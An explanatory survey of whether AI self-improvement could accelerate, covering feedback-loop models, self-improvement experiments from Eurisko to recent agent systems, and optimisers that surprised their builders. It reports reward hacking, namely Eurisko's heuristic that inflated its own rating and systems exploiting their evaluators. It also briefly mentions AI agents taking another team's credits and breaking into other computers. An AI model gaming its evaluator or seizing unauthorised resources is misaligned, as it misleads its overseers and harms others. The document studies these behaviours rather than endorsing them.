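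*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) studies the same delay using a reproduction number loosely modeled on the one in epidemiology. The number is how much an improvement in AI adds to later research, divided by how much harder it makes further progress. Suppose a small improvement could raise research productivity by 12%, but half of that gain is lost because people can't review the AI's work fast enough, and further progress becomes 8% harder. The number is then 6/8, or 0.75, and the effect fades from one generation of AI to the next. If review were fast enough to let the full 12% through, the number would be 1.5 and the effect would grow.

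The effect of an improvement can multiply by the reproduction number only once per development cycle, however fast research becomes. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect could grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. The reproduction number also falls as a research method approaches its limit. In Burtsev's reference case, if the feedback were strong enough for the number to start at 2.5, it would drop to 1.25 halfway to the method's limit and below 1 after 60% of the way. A burst of acceleration would then end even though the AI's incentive and ability to do research had not weakened. A new method could start another burst.

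Burtsev adds that companies can speed one another up. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.5 from the other's published ideas and shared tools. Neither would accelerate alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.2, so studying each company separately would miss the acceleration.

Researchers disagree about the role of data in algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite one argument that most of this progress is progress in data, such as better filtering of the text that models learn from. They cite another that better algorithms mostly let developers do more with the data they have. Developers can probably gain from better filtering only once, but they may be able to keep producing new practice tasks, and AI systems could help.

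Jafari and colleagues calculate a maximum speed of improvement from a data centre's power supply, cooling, memory and connections. Growth could continue under such a limit, though it could not be infinite. If power allowed a system to gain at most 10 points a year, it could still gain 10 points every year. For the system to plateau, the energy needed for each further point would also have to keep rising.

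A shortage can also affect only one part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes that both add to the total computing time, only one of which AI can improve. If each takes 50 hours, even eliminating one would only halve the total. Some processes also have a ceiling. Code that already uses half of a chip's power can become at most twice as fast. Some observers say that AI agents have so far reached only the low-hanging fruit. In response, *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. An early burst of improvements may therefore be a poor guide to how much more agents can improve the algorithm.

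### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI systems will quickly become far more intelligent than people. He argues that the claim requires growth to keep accelerating for a long time, and that its defenders haven't given the unusually strong evidence such an unusual claim needs. He doubts this would happen because good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process, physical resources are limited, and performance often rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

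Defenders can accept that ideas get harder to find. In Eth and Davidson's example of accelerating growth, each doubling takes 50% more papers than the last. The objection succeeds only if the difficulty rises faster than the AI's ability to do research, so it depends on how fast each one rises. Thorstad's doubt about the evidence still has force, because his opponents need r to be above 1, and the estimates don't clearly show that either.

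Bottlenecks and physical limits imply that acceleration must end. Eth and Davidson accept this but dispute that it would end soon. By their rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood, while the largest models of early 2025 took close to 10^26 to train. If people can learn so much from a hundredth of the computation, AI training probably has a lot of room to improve before it reaches a physical limit. This makes a nearby limit less likely, but it doesn't show that anybody could find the improvements quickly.

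The remaining objection, that performance rises slowly with computing power, depends on how much better performance helps research. Suppose every doubling of computing power adds the same few points to a model's test score. Those points could lead to the next doubling if each one made the model much better at research, even though the returns seem to diminish strongly. Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how much each point would have to improve research for this to happen.

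### Whether the feedback sustains itself today

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if people stopped adding researchers and computers. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

- how much algorithmic efficiency rises with research effort;
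- how much research effort rises with AI capability;
- how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency.

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. If their product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself.

They set the first quantity to 1 because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and the supply of chips have each roughly tripled every year. At that value, each doubling of efficiency needs twice as much research effort as the last. They set the third to 6.5, which means that doubling a model's efficiency adds about 4.5 points to its index score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had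 made its research 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured this increase directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Sonnet was released in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI clearly sped up engineers. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive, a productivity gain of about 9% per point. At this rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency would increase research effort by only about half, so progress would slow unless people supplied more researchers or computers.

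The true figure for this period may well be below 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would give only about 4% per point. Faster engineers also speed up only part of the research, because experiments still need computing time.

The 9% figure is an average, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. If the whole fourfold gain had come over the last eight points, each would have added about 17%, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on the assumed return to research. With a return of 2, the top of Eth and Davidson's range, the threshold would fall to about 8%, below the 9% average. With a return of 0.5, it would be about 31%. The feedback therefore appears to have been too weak to sustain itself, but a plausible change in one assumption would reverse that conclusion.

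Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They ask AI companies to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Without these figures, the second of their three quantities will remain mostly guesswork.

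Better AI also brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more computers and data, which make AI better still. In the version of the model that includes these economic loops, their effects add to that of the research loop. The research loop comes to about 0.56 on the rough figures above, so the economic loops would need to supply another 0.44 to bring the total to 1. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the economic loops but expect them to work more slowly. Political opposition could slow them further. Local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

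An acceleration could also be confined to AI research. An AI might keep getting better at shortening training runs, where changes can be tested quickly, without improving much at tasks where success is harder to judge. The loop would still sustain itself, because it needs only the abilities that produce better algorithms. The company's researchers would then see progress speed up, while customers with other kinds of work would see little change.

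## Where experiments in self-improvement level off

Researchers can observe the returns to self-improvement directly by letting a small system improve itself for several rounds and measuring each gain. Most of these experiments repeat four steps:

1. *Propose.* The system suggests a change to its answers, its software, its training data or its rules for finding further changes.
2. *Judge.* An evaluator scores the result.
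3. *Keep.* The system keeps the change if the score is better and discards it otherwise.
4. *Repeat.* The next proposal builds on whatever the system has kept.

Suppose the depot's program tries 20 changes to its route-finder each night and tests each one on last month's addresses. If one change in 20 helps, the program improves about once a night. Once it has found the easy changes and only one in 400 helps, it improves about once every 20 nights, even though it still tries 20 changes a night.

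In these experiments, researchers start the loop, choose the evaluator and decide when to stop. A plateau therefore shows that further rounds bring little improvement, but it isn't evidence of whether the system has an incentive to improve.

### Eurisko

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived Eurisko, one of the first programs designed to improve itself, in 1976 and described it in *EURISKO* (1983). His earlier program AM had arrived at mathematical concepts such as prime numbers by modifying short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. AM eventually stopped making progress because it couldn't find new heuristics, or rules of thumb, for the fields it had opened up. Eurisko could use its heuristics to change its own heuristics, so in principle it could get better at making discoveries.

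Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat gave the program a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. It simulated battles between variants, worked out rules that would have favoured each winner, and used those rules to design the next fleet. Its final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and full of small weapons, and won a national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

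Lenat helped Eurisko win. After every 12 hours or so of computing, he discarded rules he thought were bad and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%. He also said that it had found loopholes in the game rather than principles of naval design. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 aboard, which was still enough to run the ship.

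Eurisko made less progress in mathematics. It began with about 200 concepts, and in about 500 hours it evaluated another thousand and rated 200 of them interesting. Eleven were valuable new heuristics, but it found no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat thought mathematicians might have left little in these fields for simple methods to find, or that the rigid way he had organised Eurisko's mathematical knowledge might have limited it.

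Lenat thought such programs run out of useful proposals as the code they modify grows longer. Small changes to short pieces of Lisp often produce meaningful mathematics because the language suits the subject. But as AM built on its own results, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same kinds of change seldom produced anything useful. Changes to heuristics were even less likely to be useful, since many heuristics ran to more than a page. Lenat split them into labelled parts, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and useful proposals became common again. He thought Eurisko would have to keep inventing new labels as it entered new fields.

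Ken Haase, who partly rebuilt AM and Eurisko at MIT, added in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that a discovery program can continue only if it can use its new concepts to make further discoveries. One of AM's heuristics turned all lists of the same length into one standard list, which Lenat recognised as a way to represent numbers. But the heuristic couldn't work with the kind of concept it produced, so AM used it only once. Haase thought heuristics like this contributed significantly to AM's failure.

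Eurisko also had trouble when it worked on itself. Whenever it modified the code that controlled its own operation, it introduced bugs. One of its first new heuristics soon had nearly the highest possible rating. Lenat found that the rating was high because the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a promising conjecture. He had to protect part of the code from modification to prevent such exploits.

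Lenat's paper appeared while the project was still running, so it explains these obstacles but not how the project ended. He later turned to Cyc, a store of general knowledge, partly because encoding knowledge for Eurisko one field at a time frustrated him.

### What judges the change

Newer systems use language models to propose changes, which largely removes Lenat's problem of meaningless proposals. The quality of the evaluator now matters more. In their survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from strongest to weakest:

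- proof checkers, which accept only valid proofs;
- tests and benchmarks, which a faulty program can sometimes pass;
- learned judges, such as a second language model;
- the model's own confidence or opinion of its work.

They find that systems with stronger evaluators have generally improved themselves more, but they call this a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law". Strong evaluators exist mainly for code and mathematics, so the pattern may partly reflect how well language models do in those fields.

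AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google, writes programs and uses other programs to score them. Chen and colleagues credit it with faster matrix multiplication code, better scheduling in data centres and simpler circuits for AI chips. Some of these results help Google develop AI, so they feed back into the process that produced AlphaEvolve. But people specify each problem and how to score solutions, and progress on one problem doesn't necessarily help with the next.

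The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to improving itself. It rewrites the software around a fixed language model, tests each new version on coding benchmarks, and keeps an archive of versions to build on. The original Gödel machine was designed to rewrite itself only after proving that the change was useful. The Darwin version relies on test results instead, so it can make changes whose benefit nobody can prove, but its progress depends on benchmarks that people supply.

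Absolute Zero and R-Zero use self-play without outside data, in which a model invents its own practice problems. One role poses problems near the limit of what the other can solve, and both improve through training. Chen and colleagues say self-play works remarkably well where a program can check the answers, but tends to collapse if the system doesn't control what enters its training data or if its rewards no longer reflect whether answers are correct.

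A system called A-Evolve-Training ran the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Over four rounds and several weeks, it chose data, launched training runs and decided which changes to keep, all without human intervention. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and ranked eighth out of roughly 4,000. Partway through, its internal test scores reached record highs while its external score stayed flat. The system detected this and began treating unusually high internal scores as a warning.

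In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) gave agents running on two Claude models four rounds to fix each of 55 real software bugs. They measured the gains in each round by scoring every attempt on the share of tests it passed. The agents improved their answers, not themselves, but the results show how gains can change from round to round when the evaluator stays the same.

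| Loop | Judge | Rounds | Result | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 fixing bugs | Tests | 4 | Gains of 9.7, 3.6 and 3.3 points | Slowing |
| Claude Sonnet fixing bugs | Tests | 4 | Gains of 15.6, 6.8 and 2.9 points | Slowing |
| A-Evolve-Training | Benchmark scores | 4 | Final score of 0.86 | Close to the best human entry |
| Reinforcement learning on code | Pass or fail | Several training campaigns | Success rate rose, then fell, sometimes to near zero | Rise and collapse |
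| Mirror Loop, models criticising their own answers | The models themselves | 10 | Amount of new information per round fell by 55% | Going in circles |

The falling gains in the first two rows have more than one possible cause. If an agent has 100 bugs to fix and a 20% chance of fixing each remaining bug in every round, it will fix about 20 in the first round, 16 in the second and 13 in the third, even though its ability hasn't changed. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore also did a separate analysis of only the attempts that still had room to improve. Sonnet improved 42% of these in the first revision, 36% in the second and 22% in the third. This rate may still have fallen because the remaining bugs were harder.

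They found a similar pattern in 401 sessions of real AI-assisted programming, where each saved batch of changes tended to be smaller than the last. But the batches also shrank in 9,395 sessions by programmers working before AI tools existed. Large early changes followed by smaller corrections may just be how people and machines usually write code.

A learned judge can assess work that no program can check. Chen and colleagues report that language models agree with human judges about 80% of the time, but favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and answers they wrote themselves. In one test, coding agents carried out whole research projects. When automated reviewers saw only the finished papers, the best agent's scores matched those of the average human submission to a leading AI conference. Closer reviews that also checked the code and data behind the papers showed that these scores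 were too high.

A model that judges its own work has no independent way to find its errors. In the Mirror Loop experiment, models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds, and increasingly just reworded them. After a single outside check in the third round, they made progress again. This is better evidence that the evaluator matters than the general pattern in the survey, because the researchers changed the feedback while keeping the models the same.

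Models also have trouble writing lasting instructions for themselves. On SkillsBench, procedures written by people raised agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points, but those written by language models produced no measurable gain. Several groups are now trying to close this gap by having models test and revise their procedures.

### How the gains end

*The system exploits its evaluator.* Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic raised its own rating without making any discoveries. A learned judge can fail similarly, because a system optimized hard enough against it will eventually find answers that score well for the wrong reasons. Its score then keeps rising after the true quality of its answers has begun to fall. If a model rewards itself for confident answers, it mainly reinforces its most confident mistakes.

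Some researchers let the evaluator improve alongside the system, as in the Red Queen Gödel Machine. But an evaluator that learns from the system it is supposed to check may pick up the same errors. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether this approach avoids the problem or only moves it. It is encouraging that A-Evolve-Training detected that its own score was misleading, although it still had an outside score to compare with.

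*The proposals lose variety.* Suppose the depot's program invents its own practice problems and gets a reward whenever they are difficult but solvable. If one-way streets reliably produce such problems, it may invent little else. After a thousand rounds it would be excellent at handling one-way streets but would not have improved at anything else. Chen and colleagues describe the same narrowing in self-play, where the problem-poser settles on a few kinds of problems that earn rewards and the solver has little left to learn.

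*The model degrades on its own output.* Models trained on text from earlier models first lose rare facts and unusual phrasings, and their output becomes more and more uniform. This is called model collapse. Suppose one sentence in 100 mentions a rare disease, and each new model learns from only 100 sentences written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of those sentences mentions the disease. If so, the new model won't know about it, and neither will any model trained only on its output. Adding new text written by people could restore the lost knowledge.

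Researchers disagree about how serious model collapse is in practice. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites evidence that even a tiny share of machine-written data can cause it. Chen and colleagues cite researchers who treat it as an engineering problem and have successfully trained models on their own output by filtering it or correcting imbalances. They conclude that a completely closed loop degrades, but that no practical system has to be completely closed. Nobody has established how much outside data is enough.

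*The training itself becomes unstable.* A reliable evaluator doesn't guarantee lasting gains. In the reinforcement learning experiment in the table, the model's performance improved and then collapsed, even though a program correctly checked whether its code worked. Common methods of keeping a model close to its earlier behaviour didn't prevent the collapse.

### Why gains on a bounded score must shrink

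Gains also have to shrink if the score has a maximum. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues published a proof of this in September 2026. Let V₀ be a system's starting score on a scale from 0 to 1, and let η₁, η₂ and so on be its gains in successive rounds, all above zero. Since the total can't exceed 1,

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀

If a system's score rises every round but cannot exceed 100%, its gains must eventually shrink towards zero. A system that starts at 60% has 40 points left to gain, so at most 40 rounds can add a point or more, no matter how intelligent the system is or how good its evaluator is.

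The theorem is about the score, and capability can keep growing while the score levels off. Suppose a system's capability, c, doubles every round, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, and its score on a test is c/(c + 1). Its scores would be 50%, 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%. The gain per round shrinks from 17 points to 5, even though capability grows by more each round.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on quality having a fixed maximum, which an open-ended objective would not have. Conversely, they prove that if a system can gain at least some fixed amount in every round, its score will eventually pass any limit. Shrinking gains don't prove that there is a limit, because their total can still grow without limit.

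A system can also improve its tools while its underlying model stays the same. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that any fixed model has a final ceiling, but that better tools can let it make changes it couldn't make before. In their example, an agent writes a script that isolates tests, then uses it to check patches it previously couldn't check. A self-improvement loop could therefore level off with one set of tools and start to gain again with another. They propose an experiment that keeps the model fixed and adds tools one at a time, but they haven't run it.

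Running more copies of a model may not help much. If a system picks the best answer from several agents, it can't do better than the best agent, although it may reach that level sooner. A majority vote can do better, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compared 30 agents built from Claude models on 55 bugs, and for 23 of those bugs, most of the agents failed. The agents had much in common, so a more varied group might do better.

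### Zenil's argument and the introspection threshold

Zenil has proposed a more general limit on self-training, which Chen and colleagues summarise. He considers a model that learns partly from outside signals, such as human text or experimental results, and partly from its own output. He argues that if the outside share falls towards zero, the model's output loses variety and its errors grow. Such a model therefore can't improve without limit unless it keeps receiving outside signals or gains the ability to build symbolic models, which represent the world with explicit rules.

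Zenil's argument applies only if the share of training signal that comes from outside the system falls towards zero, as it would if the share were a half in the first round, a third in the second, a quarter in the third and so on. It wouldn't apply if the share stayed at 10%. A compiler or a proof checker also supplies information from outside the model, so a coding agent that keeps testing its work isn't the closed system Zenil describes. His argument is strongest for models that train on their own judgments without any outside check.

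Schaul is more optimistic about closed systems. In a position paper, he argues that an agent in one could master any capability if its feedback is informative and matches the goal, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity. The experiments show that the first two conditions are hard to meet. Feedback stops matching the goal when a system exploits its evaluator, and experience narrows when the system's proposals become less varied.

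Zhang and colleagues suggest that these systems lack the introspection needed to keep improving. They build on an idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves. They propose a similar threshold for sustained self-improvement, which a system can cross only if it can obtain a sufficiently complete description of itself, simulate how it works and use the description to choose changes.

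A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows that self-improving programs are possible, since a program can obtain its own source code and compute with it. There is also a proof that no general procedure can determine in every case whether a change is an improvement. Today's language models can arguably monitor and describe themselves to some extent, but there seems to be no evidence that they have full access to their own workings.

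The proposal is a hypothesis based on an analogy, and Zhang and colleagues accept that no existing measure of complexity would locate the threshold. They call introspection a "candidate necessary condition" for complete, autonomous self-improvement within their formal setting. It is less clear that systems need it outside that setting. AlphaEvolve can find a better circuit for an AI chip without understanding its own parameters, and AI companies regularly build better models without fully understanding the ones they have. A lack of introspection might therefore stop a model from redesigning itself alone, but not stop people and models from improving AI together through repeated testing.

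### Whether measured gains become general ability

Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that even fully automated AI research wouldn't quickly produce an AI that is superhuman in every field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He expects an isolated data centre full of AI researchers to make rapid progress on its own tests but much less progress on tasks outside. His argument runs as follows:

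1. AI systems mostly become good at what they can practise.
2. For most valuable tasks, companies have descriptions of the work but no record of how to do it.
3. Learning more efficiently from data doesn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist.
4. Simulations can't supply it, because AI researchers can't check success at tasks they don't yet understand, and because many results depend on how people will behave.
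5. Developers can therefore get the data only by putting AI to work in the economy, which takes time.

Reed compares training language models for most tasks to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. He sees programming as the main exception, because the code people have put online is the work itself.

If the depot's program practised only in a simulator where every customer was at home, it could improve every night by its own measure and still send vans to empty houses. More computing time wouldn't reveal which customers are out on Tuesday mornings, but a month of real deliveries might. The example supports Reed's claim that some information has to come from outside, but it also shows that a capable learner might not need much of it.

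The experiments support part of his case. Eurisko discovered loopholes in a game but little about real ships, and the agents that wrote research papers looked better when reviewers saw only the text. Reed adds that software maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of programming ability. In each case, the systems did better on the available measure than on the task it was meant to represent.

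The experiments described here mostly measure progress on the kind of task the system was practising, so they can't settle whether practice at measurable tasks also improves other abilities. Researchers could test this by letting a system improve itself on programming and mathematics, then giving it unfamiliar work that played no part in its training. If its results rose there too, its general ability would have improved along with the measured skills. Reed says he has seen no compelling evidence that reinforcement learning generalises this widely, though he admits he may be wrong.

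An AI might also avoid the problem by becoming very good at learning on the job, so that it wouldn't need to know about business or medicine before being deployed. Reed replies that AI researchers couldn't tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems to test them on. But they could set aside existing games, scientific data and software projects for testing, and compare how quickly each method learned them. Success would be evidence of a general ability to learn, but that ability might not extend to work such as negotiation, where feedback is slow and depends on other people.

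Reed's argument is also about an AI cut off from the world. Companies that sell AI can use results from real work to improve the next model, if their customers agree to share those results. He accepts this and doesn't think superintelligence is impossible. He expects progress outside programming to depend on how quickly companies can put AI to work and learn from the results.

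## Optimisers whose abilities exceeded what their builders expected

Reed doubts that practice on measurable tasks will do much for other abilities. Researchers have often misjudged the effects of practice even on a single task. In the best-remembered cases, an optimiser (any process that searches for options that score high on some measure) found something its builders had thought unlikely or never considered, as Eurisko did with its strange fleets. Writers on AI safety cite such cases as a reason to expect AI systems to be more capable than their developers plan for.

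Whether these cases also reveal anything about a system's own incentives depends on where the ability came from. Suppose the company behind the depot's program tested a million random variations of the route-finder, and the best one turned out to avoid traffic jams. The company might be astonished, but the skill would have come from the company's search, not from the program trying to deliver more parcels.

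### Programs that learned games by playing

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wanted computers to learn from experience so that people wouldn't have to spell out every step of a solution. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that a program could learn in 8 or 10 hours of playing time to play better than the person who wrote it.

The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the boards it could reach. Each score was a weighted sum of features, such as which side had more pieces and how freely the pieces could move. Samuel listed 38 features besides the piece count, and the program used 16 of them at a time and set their weights itself. Suppose it had scored a board at 5, and then on its next turn a search several moves ahead gave 9. The second score was usually more reliable because it drew on later positions, so the program gave more weight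 to the features that had counted in its favour and less to those that had counted against it.

Samuel didn't need to know the right weights, but he did fix the goal by making the program always treat having more pieces as good. He noted that if he had reversed the sign of that term, the program would have learned to give its pieces away more and more skilfully.

Samuel set out to build a checkers program that learned. It came to outplay him, but what surprised him was how fast it learned. After 28 games, its opponents called it a better-than-average player, though it still couldn't win certain endings with two kings against one. He thought his tests had reached the stage of diminishing returns. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* describes a later version that was much stronger but still couldn't beat the masters.

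Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, got a bigger surprise from backgammon. He used temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each prediction towards the one that follows it. Tesauro, in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, had treated it as an open question whether such methods would work on complex problems. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a neural network that estimated the outcome of a game from the current position and chose the moves for both sides. After each move, the training algorithm changed the network's weights by

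α × (Y(t+1) − Y(t)) × the sum, for k from 1 to t, of λ^(t−k) × ∇Y(k)

Y(t) is the estimate at move t, and α is a small number that sets how fast the algorithm learns. ∇Y(k) is the change in the weights that would raise the estimate at move k fastest, and λ sets how far back a correction reaches. Suppose the estimated chance of winning rises from 50% to 60% in one move. With λ at 0.7, the algorithm raises its estimate for the position just before the rise, then applies 70% of that correction to the position one move earlier and 49% to the position two moves earlier. When the game ends, the algorithm uses the actual result in place of the next estimate.

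The network began with random weights, so its first games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a normal game. Tesauro admits the method looked unlikely to teach it anything sensible. But after 200,000 games, a network given only the positions of the pieces played about as well as his earlier program, Neurogammon. That program had learned from experts' games and won a computer championship in 1989.

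Tesauro then gave the network features he had designed by hand for Neurogammon, and later versions came close to the best human players. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against top players in 1991, and version 2.1 lost one point over 40 games. For thirty years, nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls by leaving a piece exposed on a valuable point on the board, but they abandoned the move after the program's analysis favoured another. Tesauro called its level of play "well beyond what one could have expected" from earlier work.

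He offered three explanations:

- *Errors cancelled out.* If two moves were really worth 0.30 and 0.25 points, the network might have estimated 0.42 and 0.37. Both figures are wrong, but the better move still comes out ahead.
- *Dice added variety.* They led the network into positions it might otherwise never have tried, and helped ensure that even random games ended.
- *Simple rules came first.* The network quickly learned that exposed pieces are bad, for example. Such rules already beat typical beginners and gave it a base for subtler judgements.

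He doubted that a similar system would do well at chess or Go, because the value of a piece in those games depends more on the other pieces and, without dice, the system would need another source of randomness.

DeepMind later mastered both games with far larger networks that also searched through possible moves. The programs added random noise to their choice of moves during training, so Tesauro had been right about that requirement. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero from random play (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017). After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A similar network that they trained on experts' games predicted human moves better but played worse. In a 2018 paper, DeepMind reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after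 four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

DeepMind had built these programs to surpass people, so the surprise was how little human knowledge they needed. As in Samuel's and Tesauro's work, the gains came from optimisation imposed by the developers, who chose the goal and set the programs to practise.

### Circuits that used more than their designers had planned

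Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used artificial evolution to design an electronic circuit. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the task, which was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 logic cells on a reconfigurable chip. Engineers would normally use a clock or a timing component, but Thompson allowed neither. Many people thought the task was impossible because each cell responds about 100,000 times faster than the tones vary.

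A computer generated 50 random settings for the cells, loaded each onto the chip and played it bursts of both tones. A circuit's score was the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The computer kept the best circuit, bred 49 more from the high scorers with a few random changes, and repeated the process. None of the first 50 circuits could tell the tones apart. After about 4,100 generations, the best one seemed to do it perfectly.

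Only 32 of the 100 cells affected the circuit's performance. Some of these had no path of connections to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a fixed value. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. Designers of digital circuits exclude such effects because they make a circuit too hard to analyse. The evolutionary process didn't require analysis, because it tested each circuit on the real chip and kept whatever worked.

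The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly over the ten-degree temperature range it was exposed to during evolution, but less well outside that range. When Thompson loaded it onto another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and evolution needed 100 more generations to restore perfect performance. It had become very good at one task in one place, a much narrower gain than the rise in general capability that Omohundro's argument concerns.

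*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes a later experiment that unintentionally produced a radio. The aim was to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal of its own, from ten transistors. Random circuits almost never oscillate, so the score also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise, to give evolution something to build on. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

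Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough to pass the brief test. Tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. Others worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, and some stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

Bird and Layzell argue that evolution could not have found the radio in a simulation, because the programmers would have had to think of including radio waves. A simulated test can therefore miss an ability that the same optimiser would develop in the real world.

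The radio circuit gained access to a resource that nobody had given it, much as some AI agents have taken another team's credits or, in the Hugging Face incident, broken into other computers. But the circuit did this without a plan, because a few circuits happened to pick up the signals and the scoring rule selected them. Behaviour that looks like resource-seeking can therefore arise in a system that doesn't predict or want anything.

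### Hide-and-seek and few-shot learning

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents come closer to using resources for a purpose. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams in a simulated playground with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders scored when no seeker could see them, and seekers scored when they could see a hider. The scoring did not reward using objects.

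After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers then learned to climb over the walls with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could move. The researchers expected the sequence to end there, but after 380 million games the seekers began to climb onto boxes and "surf" them to the shelters. They could do this because the simulation let an agent push itself along while standing on a box and holding it. The hiders responded by locking up the boxes too.

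Competition kept the teams improving. Each new strategy made the other team's old one fail, so training kept rewarding further changes. Within a game, the hiders who locked up the ramps controlled a resource that would help them win, as the theory of instrumental incentives would predict. But the training algorithm improved both teams between games. The agents hadn't chosen to get better, and they had no action that would have changed how they learned.

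GPT-3 is a less clear case of a system exceeding its builders' expectations. OpenAI trained it to predict the next piece of text, and it could often perform a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that GPT-3 answered 64% of the questions in a trivia test correctly without examples and 71% with them. With examples, it added two-digit numbers perfectly and got 80% of three-digit sums right, but fewer than 10% of five-digit ones. It did no better than chance on a test of whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

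GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, had already shown a weaker ability to perform tasks without specific training, and Brown and colleagues built GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, partly to test whether size would strengthen that ability. The result confirmed their hypothesis, but it would have surprised someone who thought that training a model to predict text could only make it good at that. They attributed the ability to repeated patterns in text, such as lists of questions and answers, which a model can predict well only if it recognises the task from its context. GPT-3 was not trying to gain this ability, and what it learned from a prompt did not change its parameters.

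### The dispute over emergent abilities

Results like GPT-3's arithmetic led to a dispute about whether large models gain abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They listed dozens of examples, including the word-meaning test that GPT-3 had failed, on which Google's PaLM model did better than chance once it was scaled to 540 billion parameters. If abilities appear this way, developers can't know what a larger model will be able to do until they train it.

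Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparent jumps in ability came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model has to get all five digits of a sum right to earn any credit, and its errors are independent. If it gets each digit right 50% of the time, it gets 3% of the sums right. At 70% per digit it gets 17% right, and at 90% it gets 59%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. They found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in one large collection of tests occurred under two scoring rules that gave no partial credit.

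Thompson's early experiments failed because they scored a circuit only on whether its output crossed a fixed voltage, which gave no credit for partial progress.

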